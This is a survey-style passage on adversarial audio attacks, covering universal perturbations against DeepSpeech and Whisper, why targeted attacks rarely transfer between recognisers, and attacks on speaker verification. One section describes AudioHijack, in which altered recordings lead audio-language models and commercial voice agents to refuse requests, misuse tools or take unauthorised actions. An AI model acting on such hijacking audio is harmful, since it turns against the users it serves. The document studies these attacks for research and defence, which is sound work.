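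The perturbation was trained on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice and lasts about nine seconds. It was cut short for shorter recordings and padded with silence at the end for longer ones, so anything said after that reaches the recogniser unaltered.

They set limits of 100 to 400 on the change to any sample. Samples in 16-bit audio run from −32,768 to 32,767, so these limits range from 0.3% to 1.2% of full scale. They also tried the perturbations on a WaveNet-based recogniser, which they had not used to make them.

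| Limit | Share of full scale | Average level relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | −41.9 dB | 56% | not reported |
| 150 | 0.5% | −38.3 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | 0.6% | −35.8 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | 0.9% | −32.3 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | 1.2% | −29.8 dB | 88% | 63% |

At a perturbation limit of 100, the paper's results table gives a success rate of 56% on new recordings, but its comparison with random noise gives 65%. Both are far above the rate for random noise with the same limit, so the attack depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

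Success levels off at a limit of 300 on DeepSpeech but is still rising steeply at 400 on WaveNet. Neekhara and colleagues conclude that the perturbation transfers to a significant extent. But they compared it with random noise only on DeepSpeech, so some of the 63% may be errors that WaveNet would make with any noise this loud.

Hussain and colleagues later repeated the attack on DeepSpeech to test their WaveGuard detector, and got 81% at a limit of 400, compared with 88% in the original. Neekhara and Hussain led both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. They apparently made and tested the new perturbation on the same 100 recordings, which should favour the attacker, although 100 is a small training set.

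A different definition of CER may also have lowered the rate. The WaveGuard paper divides the number of edits by the length of the longer transcript, while the earlier paper divides by the length of the original. If an attack turns a 20-character transcript into one of 30 characters with 14 edits, the CER is 0.70 by the earlier definition and 0.47 by the later one, so the attack succeeds only under the earlier definition. Hussain and colleagues say they used the earlier paper's criterion, but don't say which denominator they used with it.

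Relative to the peak of the input, the limit of 400 for speech is nearly the same as the limit of 10 for images. A change of 10 in a pixel value is 3.9% of full scale, and the brightest values in a photograph are usually close to the maximum. The limits for speech are much smaller fractions of full scale, but recordings rarely use the full scale. At the limit of 400, the perturbation was on average 29.8 dB below the peak of the speech, or about 3.2% of it. The perturbation is still more noticeable in speech than in images, because it continues through pauses, where nothing masks it.

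### Muting Whisper

Raina and colleagues attacked Whisper by placing a sound before the speech instead of adding noise to the speech itself. They optimised a single 0.64-second sound to make Whisper output its end-of-transcript token first, and so transcribe nothing, whatever recording followed.

Each of eight models was attacked with its own sound. The models came in four sizes (tiny, base, small and medium), each with an English-only version, marked ".en", and a multilingual one. On 2,939 new recordings of people reading audiobooks, the share of empty transcripts ranged from 97.8% for the multilingual medium model to 99.7% for tiny.en. On talks, television broadcasts and short clips from volunteers, it ranged from 92% to 100%.

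The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium model, the recordings that it still transcribed averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for those it left blank. Even when the attack failed, it removed many of the words.

Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first token responded to small changes in each part of the audio. When the attack on the tiny model succeeded, the token was about 170 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When the attack failed, the token was more sensitive to the speech.

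They limited the sound to 2% of full scale and describe it as imperceptible because it is short and quiet, and its spectrogram looks like faint static. They didn't run a listening test. The sound comes before the speech, so the words can't mask it, and a listener in a quiet room might well hear it. However, a short burst of static at the start of a recording would hardly seem suspicious.

The attack was less reliable when the multilingual models translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. The sound made for the tiny model still produced empty output for 94% to nearly 100% of recordings, depending on the language. For the medium model, the rates were 11% for French, 51% for German, 22% for Russian and 16% for Korean. Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers less well to languages further from English. The results don't show this consistently, since French had the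 medium model's lowest rate and Korean had the small model's highest.

The attack didn't transfer between models at all. The sounds made for the multilingual tiny and medium models never produced an empty transcript on the other sizes, in any of the six combinations tested. The transcripts were also as long as usual, so the attack didn't partly succeed either.

Training one sound on several models at once helped a little. A sound trained on tiny.en, base.en and small.en muted tiny.en and base.en at least 98% of the time but never muted small.en. Another sound, trained on those three models and medium.en, muted only tiny.en and medium.en.

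Raina and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the end-of-transcript token having no corresponding sound in real speech. Each model may therefore connect a different sound with it, whereas all models have to connect roughly the same sound with a real word such as "boy". To test this, they measured how much each token's position relative to ordinary words differs between two models. They expected a sound that mutes both models to exist only if this difference is about as small for the end token as it usually is for real words.

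For tiny.en and base.en, the difference for the end token was 12.1, above their cut-off of 6.3, which suggests that no single sound should mute both models. Yet the sound trained on three models muted both. The explanation may still be right, but the measure doesn't reliably predict which models can share a sound.

### Assistants that take sound and text

Large audio-language models accept a recording together with a spoken or typed request, such as "summarise this meeting". Some can also use tools, such as web search or email. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who can alter the recording but can't see or change the request. Their attack, AudioHijack, is meant to make the model misbehave whatever the user asks.

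AudioHijack is universal in a different sense, because it keeps one altered recording fixed while the requests vary, instead of applying one perturbation to many recordings. The attacker can therefore fit the perturbation to a particular recording and doesn't have to hide the same perturbation in recordings with pauses in different places.

They attacked 13 models, trying to induce six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing a request to misusing a tool. Average success rates were between 79% and 96% on requests that they had not used to make the recordings. Inducing a specific behaviour is much harder than changing a label, but these rates don't measure whether the same perturbation would work on another recording.

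The attack hides the perturbation by shaping it like the echo of a room. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the result imperceptible and report high acoustic fidelity. People expect echo in a recording, so the attack could also go unnoticed even where a listener could hear a difference from the original.

The researchers made the recordings with full access to each model's weights. Using recordings made on their own computers, they also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions, and they reported the vulnerabilities to both companies. Many providers publish their models or close variants, so an attacker can often work on a model very similar to the target. Success against these agents is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than success against an unrelated model would be.

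### Signal, task or measure

Part of the spread in success rates comes from differences in what counts as success. When the attack on Whisper's tiny model failed to produce an empty transcript, the new transcript still had a word error rate of 88% against the original, nearly all from missing words. Most of these failures would probably have passed the test used for DeepSpeech. Only 27% of WaveNet's transcripts passed that test at a limit of 150, but their average character error rate was 0.37. If any changed transcript had counted, as any changed label does for images, the success rate would almost certainly have been much higher.

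The task also affects how well a universal attack works. A dominant class limits the fooling rate more when there are twelve classes than when there are 1,000, as in ImageNet. Whisper has an end-of-transcript token, so one wrong choice at the start can remove a whole transcript. This weakness comes from writing text one token at a time and isn't specific to sound. Attacks succeed less often when Whisper translates, which may also be due to the task, but the speech was in another language too, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

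It is harder to show that the signal itself makes universal attacks more or less successful. The closest comparison is between two classifiers of one-second spoken commands. Vadillo and Santana attacked one that receives MFCCs and fooled it on 47% of clips, while Abdoli and colleagues attacked one that receives the waveform and fooled it on 83% to 88%. However, the perturbations in the second study peaked 15 to 18 dB higher relative to the speech, or at roughly six to eight times the amplitude. This could account for the whole difference in success, without any effect from the input representation.

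The type of signal makes a clearer difference to how evenly a fixed perturbation affects different inputs. Vadillo and Santana's fully universal perturbation was 38 dB below the peak of an average "up" clip but only 24 dB below that of a "silence" clip. Recordings also differ in length, and both the nine-second perturbation for DeepSpeech and the short sound for Whisper leave more of a long recording untouched. Photographs avoid this second problem because one perturbation covers the whole of every resized image.

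## Why targeted attacks rarely transferred between speech recognisers

Around 2021, targeted attacks made for a single recording usually worked on the surrogate, the speech recogniser used to create the perturbation, but almost never on any other recogniser. Researchers had already shown targeted attacks on images that did transfer. Raina and colleagues had the same problem with a sound that muted one size of Whisper, which had no effect on the sizes they had not used to make it.

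Targeted attacks often fail to transfer between large image classifiers too, so the contrast with audio was less sharp than it sounds. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that a second classifier rarely gave a targeted image the chosen label, even with more distortion. Making each image on several networks at once helped, and *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites success rates of 40%, 24% and 11% on three networks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one team's untargeted attack transferred to many undefended networks about 90% of the time or more, but the team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) put the average chance of targeted transfer in its image experiment at 2%. *Evaluating Adversarial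 Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes targeted transfer on ImageNet as far rarer than untargeted transfer.

What stood out about speech was that targeted attacks failed even between copies of the same recogniser.

### Copies of DeepSpeech

For their survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. They then picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter each one so that DeepSpeech would transcribe it as one of eleven phrases, such as "open the door".

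The attack produced 17,243 adversarial recordings. Some had faint perturbations, and others had louder ones that made the surrogate more confident in the target phrase. None of them made another copy output the phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcripts. Training a copy with the same seed as the surrogate made no difference.

To check whether the attack method caused the failures, the researchers also tried projected gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner's method tends to stop near the decision boundary, while projected gradient descent continues past it and produces more confident results. None of the 239,968 recordings they made this way transferred either.

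These totals are larger than the number of independent attacks, because the researchers saved many versions of each attack as it progressed. The 98 recordings and eleven phrases allowed at most 1,078 combinations for each surrogate. A success rate of zero across all of them is still strong evidence about DeepSpeech.

Attacks did transfer when the target was very close to the original transcript. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", for example, the recogniser's second choice might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Abdullah and colleagues used the second and third choices as targets:

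| Target | Transfer with fainter perturbations | Transfer with louder perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |

They attribute the failure of the other attacks to graphics processors, which don't perform a calculation in exactly the same way each time. Tiny differences can build up during training, so two copies trained with the same seed can end up with different decision boundaries. But researchers train image networks on the same processors, so this doesn't explain why such differences would matter more for speech.

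### One change at a time

Three of the same researchers took part in a follow-up study, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar et al., 2022). The study used ablation, which removes or replaces one component at a time to see what it contributes. The researchers started with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed.

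The researchers therefore built a much smaller recogniser with the same main parts. It computes MFCCs, passes them through a recurrent network and outputs a character for every frame. It has about 250,000 adjustable weights and recognises the spoken digits one to nine in one-second clips.

The researchers trained five copies of a speech recogniser with identical settings, including the seed. They took clips that all five recognised correctly and perturbed each one towards every wrong digit. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and they saved the result every 50 steps if the surrogate (the copy used to create the attack) was more than 99% confident in the target. This gave 4,050 adversarial recordings, which they tried on the other four copies. They counted an attack as transferred if another copy also output the target digit.

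The transfer rate for the control version averaged 42%. The test was then repeated on five new copies, trained after one change to that version. "Agreement" in the table is how often the copies gave the same answer to ordinary inputs.

| Version | Transfer rate | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42% | 95% | 92% |
| Images as input | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| MFCCs removed | 60% | 95% | 94% |
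| Recurrent network replaced by convolution | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| One label per clip instead of a sequence | 99% | not stated | not stated |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% | 92% | 87% |
| Four-word sequences | 4% | 95% | 86% |

The largest increase in transfer came from replacing the sequence of characters with a single label. In the control, the attacker has to get the right character in every frame that matters, and a few wrong frames can turn "cat" into "hat". With a single label, the network combines the evidence from the whole clip into one prediction, as an image classifier does with an image.

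Replacing the recurrent network with a convolution of about the same size also had a large effect. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues note that attacks on other recurrent systems had failed to transfer too, but they don't establish why. A recurrent network may carry a small difference between two copies from an early frame into all the later frames, whereas in a convolution the difference affects only nearby frames. They didn't test this explanation.

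These two results also show that, in this small system, neither the recurrent network nor the sequence output blocked many attacks without the other. 88% of attacks transferred with the convolutional version, which still output a sequence, and 99% with the single-label version, which still had a recurrent network.

The researchers think that converting audio to MFCCs discards fine detail, which gives the network smoother decision boundaries that are harder to exploit with a transferred attack. Their evidence is that the transfer rate hardly changed as the attack ran with MFCCs, but without them it fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, as the perturbation became too specific to the surrogate. But 57% is still well above the control's 42%, so this pattern doesn't explain why removing MFCCs helped attacks transfer.

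A perturbation that produces the target word on the surrogate may produce a neighbouring word on another copy, and a larger vocabulary, here 30 words, contains more neighbours. The copies also agreed less often on ordinary clips, which probably accounts for some of the drop in transfer. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues argue that a five-point fall in agreement is too small to explain a fall of more than 20 points in transfer.

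A test of longer outputs joined four clips together, for example "one nine one nine", and found a transfer rate of 4%. This is close to the rate expected if each word transferred independently at the control's rate of 42%, in which case all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03).

### Images in an audio pipeline

For the image version, the researchers used handwritten digits of 128 by 128 pixels. They joined each image's rows end to end into a sequence of 16,384 numbers, about as long as a one-second clip, and fed it to the speech recogniser as if it were sound. Attacks on these images transferred 19% of the time, less than half as often as attacks on speech.

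They also trained an ordinary image network of about the same size on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Every targeted attack on this network transferred, although copies of it agreed less often (89%) than copies of the speech recogniser did.

These results suggest that targeted attacks failed to transfer mainly because of the recognisers' design and output, rather than because of sound itself. Attacks on handwritten digits transferred easily between image networks but poorly between speech recognisers. Attacks on spoken digits transferred almost every time when the recogniser had to give only one label.

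Laying the rows end to end destroys much of an image's structure, so the 19% isn't evidence that images are generally harder to transfer than sound. Each pixel ends up 128 places from the one that was directly below it. At 16,000 samples per second, a vertical pen stroke becomes a pulse that repeats 125 times a second, which the MFCC step treats like a low hum. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues also suggest that this rearrangement affects the features and the decision boundaries. The result shows that the pipeline puts images at a disadvantage, and a fair comparison would need a network suited to each kind of signal.

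The comparison with MNIST isn't exact either. The MNIST images were smaller, and the researchers used a different attack that strictly limited the perturbation. That limit should have made transfer harder, though, so it can't explain the higher rate.

### Long targets

A real speech recogniser outputs much more than a single digit, so WaveGuard's argument about time steps also applies to transfer. If each of 20 outputs transferred independently with a probability of 0.9, all 20 would transfer only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. For the whole phrase to transfer half the time, each output would need a probability of about 0.97.

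Real outputs are not independent, because two recognisers that respond differently to one frame probably respond differently to the next one too. Errors therefore cluster, which makes complete success more likely for the same average success rate per output. If all 20 outputs succeeded or failed together, the phrase would transfer 90% of the time. With CTC, individual frames can also be wrong without changing the text. But an early mistake can change the context for the rest of the phrase.

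Length can't be the whole explanation for DeepSpeech. "Open the door" has only three words, so at the digit recogniser's rate of 42% per word, it should have transferred about 7% of the time. None of the 2,253 recordings with this target did. Individual words must therefore transfer much less often between copies of DeepSpeech than between copies of the digit recogniser, likely because DeepSpeech has a larger vocabulary and is a larger model.

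Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested more directly whether a difficult target prevents transfer. Their first experiment used images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. An ordinary targeted attack only has to make the chosen class the most likely one. They made the task harder by also choosing which classes should rank second, third and so on.

With one chosen class, more than 30% of attacks transferred. Specifying more places lowered the transfer rate to nearly 10%, which the paper describes as no better than chance. The attacks still worked on the surrogate more than 95% of the time, so the harder target mainly affected transfer.

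They then tried an easier speech task on five small recognisers, adding only the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these attacks transferred, compared with 0% for the full phrases in the DeepSpeech experiment. The recognisers had a different design, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but both experiments suggest that speech attacks transfer more easily when the target is simpler. The same holds for images, where attacks stop transferring once the target is specific enough.

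They argue that an attack depends on features the surrogate uses to recognise its input, and that the attack transfers only if the other model uses them too. More specific targets require more of these features, and a full sentence requires many. Two recognisers can reach the same accuracy with different features because speech contains a lot of redundant information. For example, people can understand speech even when most of its frequencies are missing.

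### From the small recogniser to real ones

Quiet attacks may transfer less often than the attacks in the ablation did. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues penalised large perturbations but set no upper limit on their size, apart from keeping the samples within the valid range. In the DeepSpeech experiment, louder perturbations transferred several times as often as faint ones when the target was close to the original. Loudness could also explain some of the difference in transfer between versions, if the attack needed a louder perturbation to reach 99% confidence on one version than on another.

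A more serious problem is that the recogniser was tiny. The researchers chose it because nothing they changed in DeepSpeech had any effect, so they couldn't confirm their findings on the system they wanted to explain. Removing the recurrent network had doubled the transfer rate on spoken digits, but when they trained several full-size recognisers without one, on about 1,000 hours of speech, no attack transferred between them.

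Olivier and colleagues got a similar result with wav2vec 2.0, which uses neither MFCCs nor a recurrent network. They trained two sizes of it from scratch on transcribed speech and attacked each one to see whether the other would output the target. Only 19% to 23% of the characters matched the target, when two unrelated sentences already match by 15% to 20%. In large recognisers, then, removing the MFCCs and the recurrent network together still isn't enough. (Versions pretrained on unlabelled speech behaved very differently.)

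The part that assembles the text also seems to matter in full-size recognisers. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked a CTC recogniser and tested the resulting audio on another recogniser with the same encoder but a separate decoder to write the text. The untargeted attack transferred very well, with a word error rate of 121%, but the targeted attack had a word error rate of 86% against the target phrase, so most of the phrase was wrong. The targeted error rate was 96% or higher between recognisers that shared no components.

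A targeted attack has to change the encoder's summary of the sound so that a particular decoder turns it into particular words, and the second recogniser's decoder evidently turns the same summary into different words. An untargeted attack only has to disturb the summary, which both recognisers receive.

The ablation therefore shows which components can hinder transfer, but not how much each one hinders it in a real recogniser. There was also only one set of five copies of each version, so the differences between versions include some random variation from training. This variation is unlikely to explain a change from 42% to 99%, but it makes the smaller effect of removing MFCCs less certain.

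### Overfitting to the surrogate

Chen and colleagues argued instead that the DeepSpeech attacks failed because the perturbations had overfitted the surrogate, meaning they relied on quirks of that particular copy. On this view, a better attack could transfer, and the robustness of the perturbation matters more than the similarity of the two models.

They tested this by making the same basic attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 more robust. They added random noise during the optimisation and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz, much as earlier researchers had done for attacks played through a loudspeaker. The perturbation has to still work with the noise added, so it can't depend on very fine details of the surrogate.

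Each attack hid a phrase in a two-second clip of a song. The researchers saved 150 versions of each and tried the successful ones on later releases of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's commercial speech recognition, which they accessed both through its programming interface (API) and through its website. Five of the ten phrases transferred:

| Target phrase | Successful on surrogate | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft API | Microsoft website |
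|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 | 90 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 | 71 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 | 69 |

DeepSpeech 0.3.0 gave almost the same results as 0.2.0. For the remaining five phrases, the other systems sometimes output a fragment, such as "to my home" instead of "navigate to my home".

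These results show that targeted attacks could transfer, even to a system whose design and training data the attacker didn't know. They also support the claim that similarity between models doesn't alone determine whether an attack transfers. "Turn off the light" worked on Microsoft's API in 87 of 92 cases but never on the next version of the surrogate.

The versions of each phrase are snapshots of one attack, saved every ten steps, so 140 successes out of 141 is weaker evidence than it would be from 141 separate attacks. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's five. They added a word, such as "hey", before each phrase and didn't require the recogniser to transcribe that word. The looser standard can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Abdullah and colleagues had also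 checked the top ten transcripts and found none of their target phrases.

Loudness is harder to rule out. The SNR was between about 4 and 12 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 6% to 40% of the music's energy. A perturbation that loud can contain more of the features of real speech, which any recogniser should respond to. Carlini and Wagner's original attacks on DeepSpeech were much quieter, on average 31 dB below the recording when measured by peak amplitude.

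The timing of the words may matter too. Chen and colleagues compared how DeepSpeech lined up the letters of "weather" with the sound in synthetic speech and in their attacks. The timing was closer to that of synthetic speech in attacks on one-second and two-second clips than in attacks on four-second clips, and two-second clips gave their best results. In an extreme case they describe, the whole word lasts about 120 milliseconds, too short for a person to say. The surrogate may recognise such a word, but another recogniser that lines up sounds and letters differently may not.

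They also used a method from earlier work to attack Kaldi, the recogniser Schönherr and colleagues had used. For two phrases, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", they made recordings that fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services.

Preventing overfitting to the surrogate isn't always enough to make an attack transfer. Olivier and colleagues made their attacks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step so that the perturbation can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout greatly improved transfer with pretrained recognisers, but the attacks still failed to transfer with recognisers trained from scratch. Their main attacks, at an SNR of about 30 dB, were far quieter than those of Chen and colleagues, so it's unclear whether the loudness or the method explains the different results.

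The two explanations are compatible. A long, specific target requires the perturbation to use many of the surrogate's features, so it is more likely to rely on some that other recognisers don't share. More robust optimisation favours more widely shared features, but these may require a louder perturbation. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) still attributes the lack of transfer to most audio attacks being made on individual models. Researchers could separate the effects of loudness and overfitting by repeating the DeepSpeech experiment with and without the added noise and frequency limit, at the same SNR.

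## When audio attacks do transfer

The copies of DeepSpeech in the failed experiments started from random weights and trained only on transcribed speech. Many newer recognisers start from a network already trained on a large collection of recordings, and targeted attacks transfer between these recognisers much more easily. Attacks also transfer more often when the attacker accepts any wrong output, when the model gives one answer per recording, and when the surrogate and target models take the same kind of input.

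### Recognisers with similar pretraining

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from recordings without transcripts. The training program hides parts of the sound, and the network predicts them from the rest. wav2vec 2.0 picks the hidden piece out of several candidates, while HuBERT predicts which group of similar sounds the hidden piece belongs to. Engineers then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech.

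Olivier and colleagues tested whether targeted attacks transfer between such recognisers. They used 85 recordings of three to seven seconds from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Each attack's target was the transcript of an unrelated recording of similar length.

They optimised each perturbation against wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together, minimising the sum of the two models' errors. Of the versions produced over 10,000 steps, they kept the one that came closest to the target on a third model, Data2Vec, which helped avoid versions that had overfitted the two surrogates. The average SNR was 30 dB.

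The success score is 1 minus the word error rate against the target sentence, with negative values set to zero. A score of 50% therefore means that the model transcribed roughly half the target's words, not that half the attacks produced the whole sentence.

| Recogniser attacked | Speech used for pretraining | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light (audiobooks) | 81% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% |
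| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | LibriSpeech | 51–56% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 50% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 22% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 20% |
| Four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining | none | 6–8% |

The six highest scores are for recognisers pretrained on the same kind of audio as the surrogates. WavLM was pretrained on some of the same audio, mixed with other speech, and its score was much lower. The type of pretraining data therefore seems to matter, as well as pretraining itself.

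The same recordings were far more effective as untargeted attacks. Measured against the original words, the error rate was at least 100% on all eight pretrained recognisers. It was 63% to 91% on the four others, even though they rarely output the attacker's sentence.

These results also help answer whether a louder perturbation would have transferred in the DeepSpeech experiments. When Olivier and colleagues lowered the SNR to 22 dB, success on HuBERT XLarge rose from 81% to 95%, but it fell on all four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. More noise evidently didn't make up for the lack of pretraining. However, these perturbations were still much quieter than those that transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's service, which had SNRs of about 4 to 12 dB.

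Language models raised the attack's success rate, from 64% to 81% on HuBERT XLarge. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so a language model that favours plausible word sequences could correct some of the attack's remaining mistakes.

### Is pretraining the cause?

The recognisers in the table differ in more than their pretraining. To isolate its effect, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had 60,000 hours of pretraining, 960 hours or none. They attacked each version using the others as surrogates, one at a time, with only 1,000 steps. These weaker attacks got few whole words right, so the researchers measured success by characters instead. A score of about 20% or less on this measure is no better than chance.

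| Surrogate | Success on pretrained versions | Success on versions without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on 960 hours | 25–47% | 7–11% |
| No pretraining, trained on 960 hours | 2–4% | 19–23% |

The table leaves out pairs that shared the same pretrained weights, which would have made transfer easier.

The versions without pretraining were also less accurate, with word error rates of 9% and 11% on ordinary speech, compared with 2% to 3% for the fully fine-tuned pretrained ones. To test whether this explained their resistance to the attacks, Olivier and colleagues added two pretrained versions that they expected to be inaccurate because they were fine-tuned on only ten hours or one hour of transcribed speech. These had error rates of 11% and 24.5%, yet attacks from surrogates with different pretraining scored 37% to 43% on them, so low accuracy doesn't explain the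 resistance.

Olivier and colleagues conclude that both the surrogate and the target need pretraining for attacks to transfer. Their evidence is good for the target but weaker for the surrogate, because the surrogates without pretraining also had low accuracy, which may explain why they were poor surrogates. Attacks made on the two inaccurate pretrained versions also failed on the larger models, scoring only 3% to 13%.

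Pretraining alone isn't enough for attacks to transfer. In these single-surrogate tests, attacks made with the large wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on LibriSpeech scored zero at the word level on every HuBERT and Data2Vec model. HuBERT Large was a much better surrogate, with scores of 55% on its larger version and 39% on both Data2Vec Large and the wav2vec 2.0 model with the most pretraining. The high scores in the main experiment therefore also depended on well-chosen surrogates and a longer optimisation.

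Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks have more features in common. A network that has to predict hidden parts of a recording must represent more of the signal than one trained only to transcribe speech, so two such networks probably learn more of the same features. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the overlap.

A more recent attack works directly on such features. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) converts a recording x into self-supervised features with an encoder E, adds a perturbation δ to the features, and turns the result back into sound with a vocoder V:

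attacked recording = V(E(x) + δ)

In this untargeted attack, the attacker optimises δ on a public recogniser and then tries the recording on an unknown one. The vocoder rebuilds the whole waveform rather than making a small addition to the original samples, so waveform measures such as SNR may not describe the change well.

### From a public model to its private versions

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. *TransferBreaker* tests whether this protects them from adversarial examples. The attacker makes each perturbation on the public base model and never queries the private one.

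A simple approximation shows when this should work. Let u be the direction in which a small change to the recording raises the base model's error fastest. A perturbation of size ε in this direction changes the private model's error by approximately

ε × (∇L · u)

where ∇L is the gradient of the private model's error. If the two models are sensitive to similar changes, ∇L and u point in similar directions, and the private model's error rises too. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually makes small adjustments, so much of this similarity is likely to remain.

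The experiment used two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, which supports more than 1,000 languages. Nafez and the other researchers fine-tuned each model separately on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave twelve private models. At an SNR of at least 27 dB, the attack raised their average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, with individual results ranging from 68% to 110%. The average on the base models was 136%, so the attack was weaker on the fine-tuned models but still very damaging.

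Longer fine-tuning hardly helped. After 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the error rate under attack was still about 82%, only four or five percentage points lower than after 30 hours.

The type of error depended on how the recogniser generated text. Whisper often produced fluent sentences that were not in the audio, because each wrong token became context for the next. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. A reader would have to know what the speaker had said to see the error. The CTC models more often broke words into misspelt fragments.

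These results are consistent with the failures on DeepSpeech, where attacks had to make the target write a chosen phrase. Here, an attack succeeds if it causes enough errors of any kind. *TransferBreaker* did not test targeted attacks, so it remains unknown how often an attack that produces a chosen sentence on a base model would also produce it on that model's private versions.

The main experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage came from the shared weights, because every private model was attacked using its own base model. In the tests by Olivier and colleagues, the same recordings disrupted even unrelated recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. The attacks probably succeeded in large part because they were untargeted.

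*TransferBreaker* also offers a defence that fine-tunes the private model on both clean and attacked recordings. About half of the attacked recordings use perturbations from the base model alone, and the rest use perturbations that combine gradients from the base and private models. An added penalty keeps the private model's internal representation of attacked speech close to the base model's representation of the clean version.

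With this defence, the average error rate under attack was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning, which uses perturbations made on the private model as it trains. The error rate on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

An attacker who knows about the defence can train a surrogate in the same way. This attack raised the average error rate of the six private models tested to 43.1%, from 24% when the attacker used only the public base. The error rate with standard adversarial fine-tuning was 45.0%, so most of the new method's advantage disappeared.

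The tests against the defence give better evidence that similarity between models matters, because the target and the noise limit stayed the same while the surrogate changed. These are the results for one Whisper model in Polish:

| What the attacker used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| The public base model | 24.2% |
| A surrogate with the same defence, trained on other data | 44.1% |
| A surrogate with the same defence, trained on the same data | 48.6% |
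| The private model itself | 57.5% |

### Speaker recognition

When researchers changed the small digit recogniser to give a single label, targeted attacks transferred between its copies 99% of the time. Speaker recognition also gives a single answer, but targeted attacks on it used to transfer poorly.

A speaker recognition system converts a voice into a list of numbers and compares it with those of the enrolled speakers. It accepts the closest match only if the similarity score is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects the voice as a stranger's. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) altered recordings of strangers so that systems would accept them as coming from a chosen enrolled speaker.

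Chen and colleagues first measured how well a standard attack transferred between nine open systems. Even with the best single surrogate for each target, the attack succeeded less than 6% of the time on six systems, and 12%, 39% and 47% of the time on the other three. They report that transfer could be low even when surrogate and target shared the same design, training data and features.

The threshold may explain part of the difference from the digit recogniser. To turn "three" into "five", an attacker only has to make "five" score higher than the other digits. To impersonate a speaker, the attacker also has to raise that speaker's score above a fixed level, so a perturbation that raises it too little fails.

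Chen and colleagues made three changes to the attack:

- They optimised only the chosen speaker's score. Loss functions borrowed from image attacks also lower the other speakers' scores, which can improve the loss without getting the chosen speaker past the threshold.
- They combined several surrogates, and rescaled their errors so that no single model dominated.
- At each step, they randomly altered the sound or its features, for example by adding echo or noise, changing the speed, or removing some frequencies.

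They then tested three commercial services without querying them while making the attacks:

| Service | Standard attack | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 18.9% | 89.6% |
| iFlytek | 16.0% | 46.1% |
| TalentedSoft | 8.9% | 40.1% |

In this test, the attacker had the same recordings the services had used to enrol the speakers. When the attacker had different recordings of the same people, which is more realistic, the improved attack succeeded 82.8%, 39.5% and 27.4% of the time. It also worked when played through a loudspeaker against Google Assistant (60%), Apple's Siri (46%) and Alibaba's TMall Genie (70%).

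On Azure, the first two changes raised success from 18.9% to 42.8%, and the random alterations raised it to 89.6%. This supports the overfitting explanation from the DeepSpeech debate.

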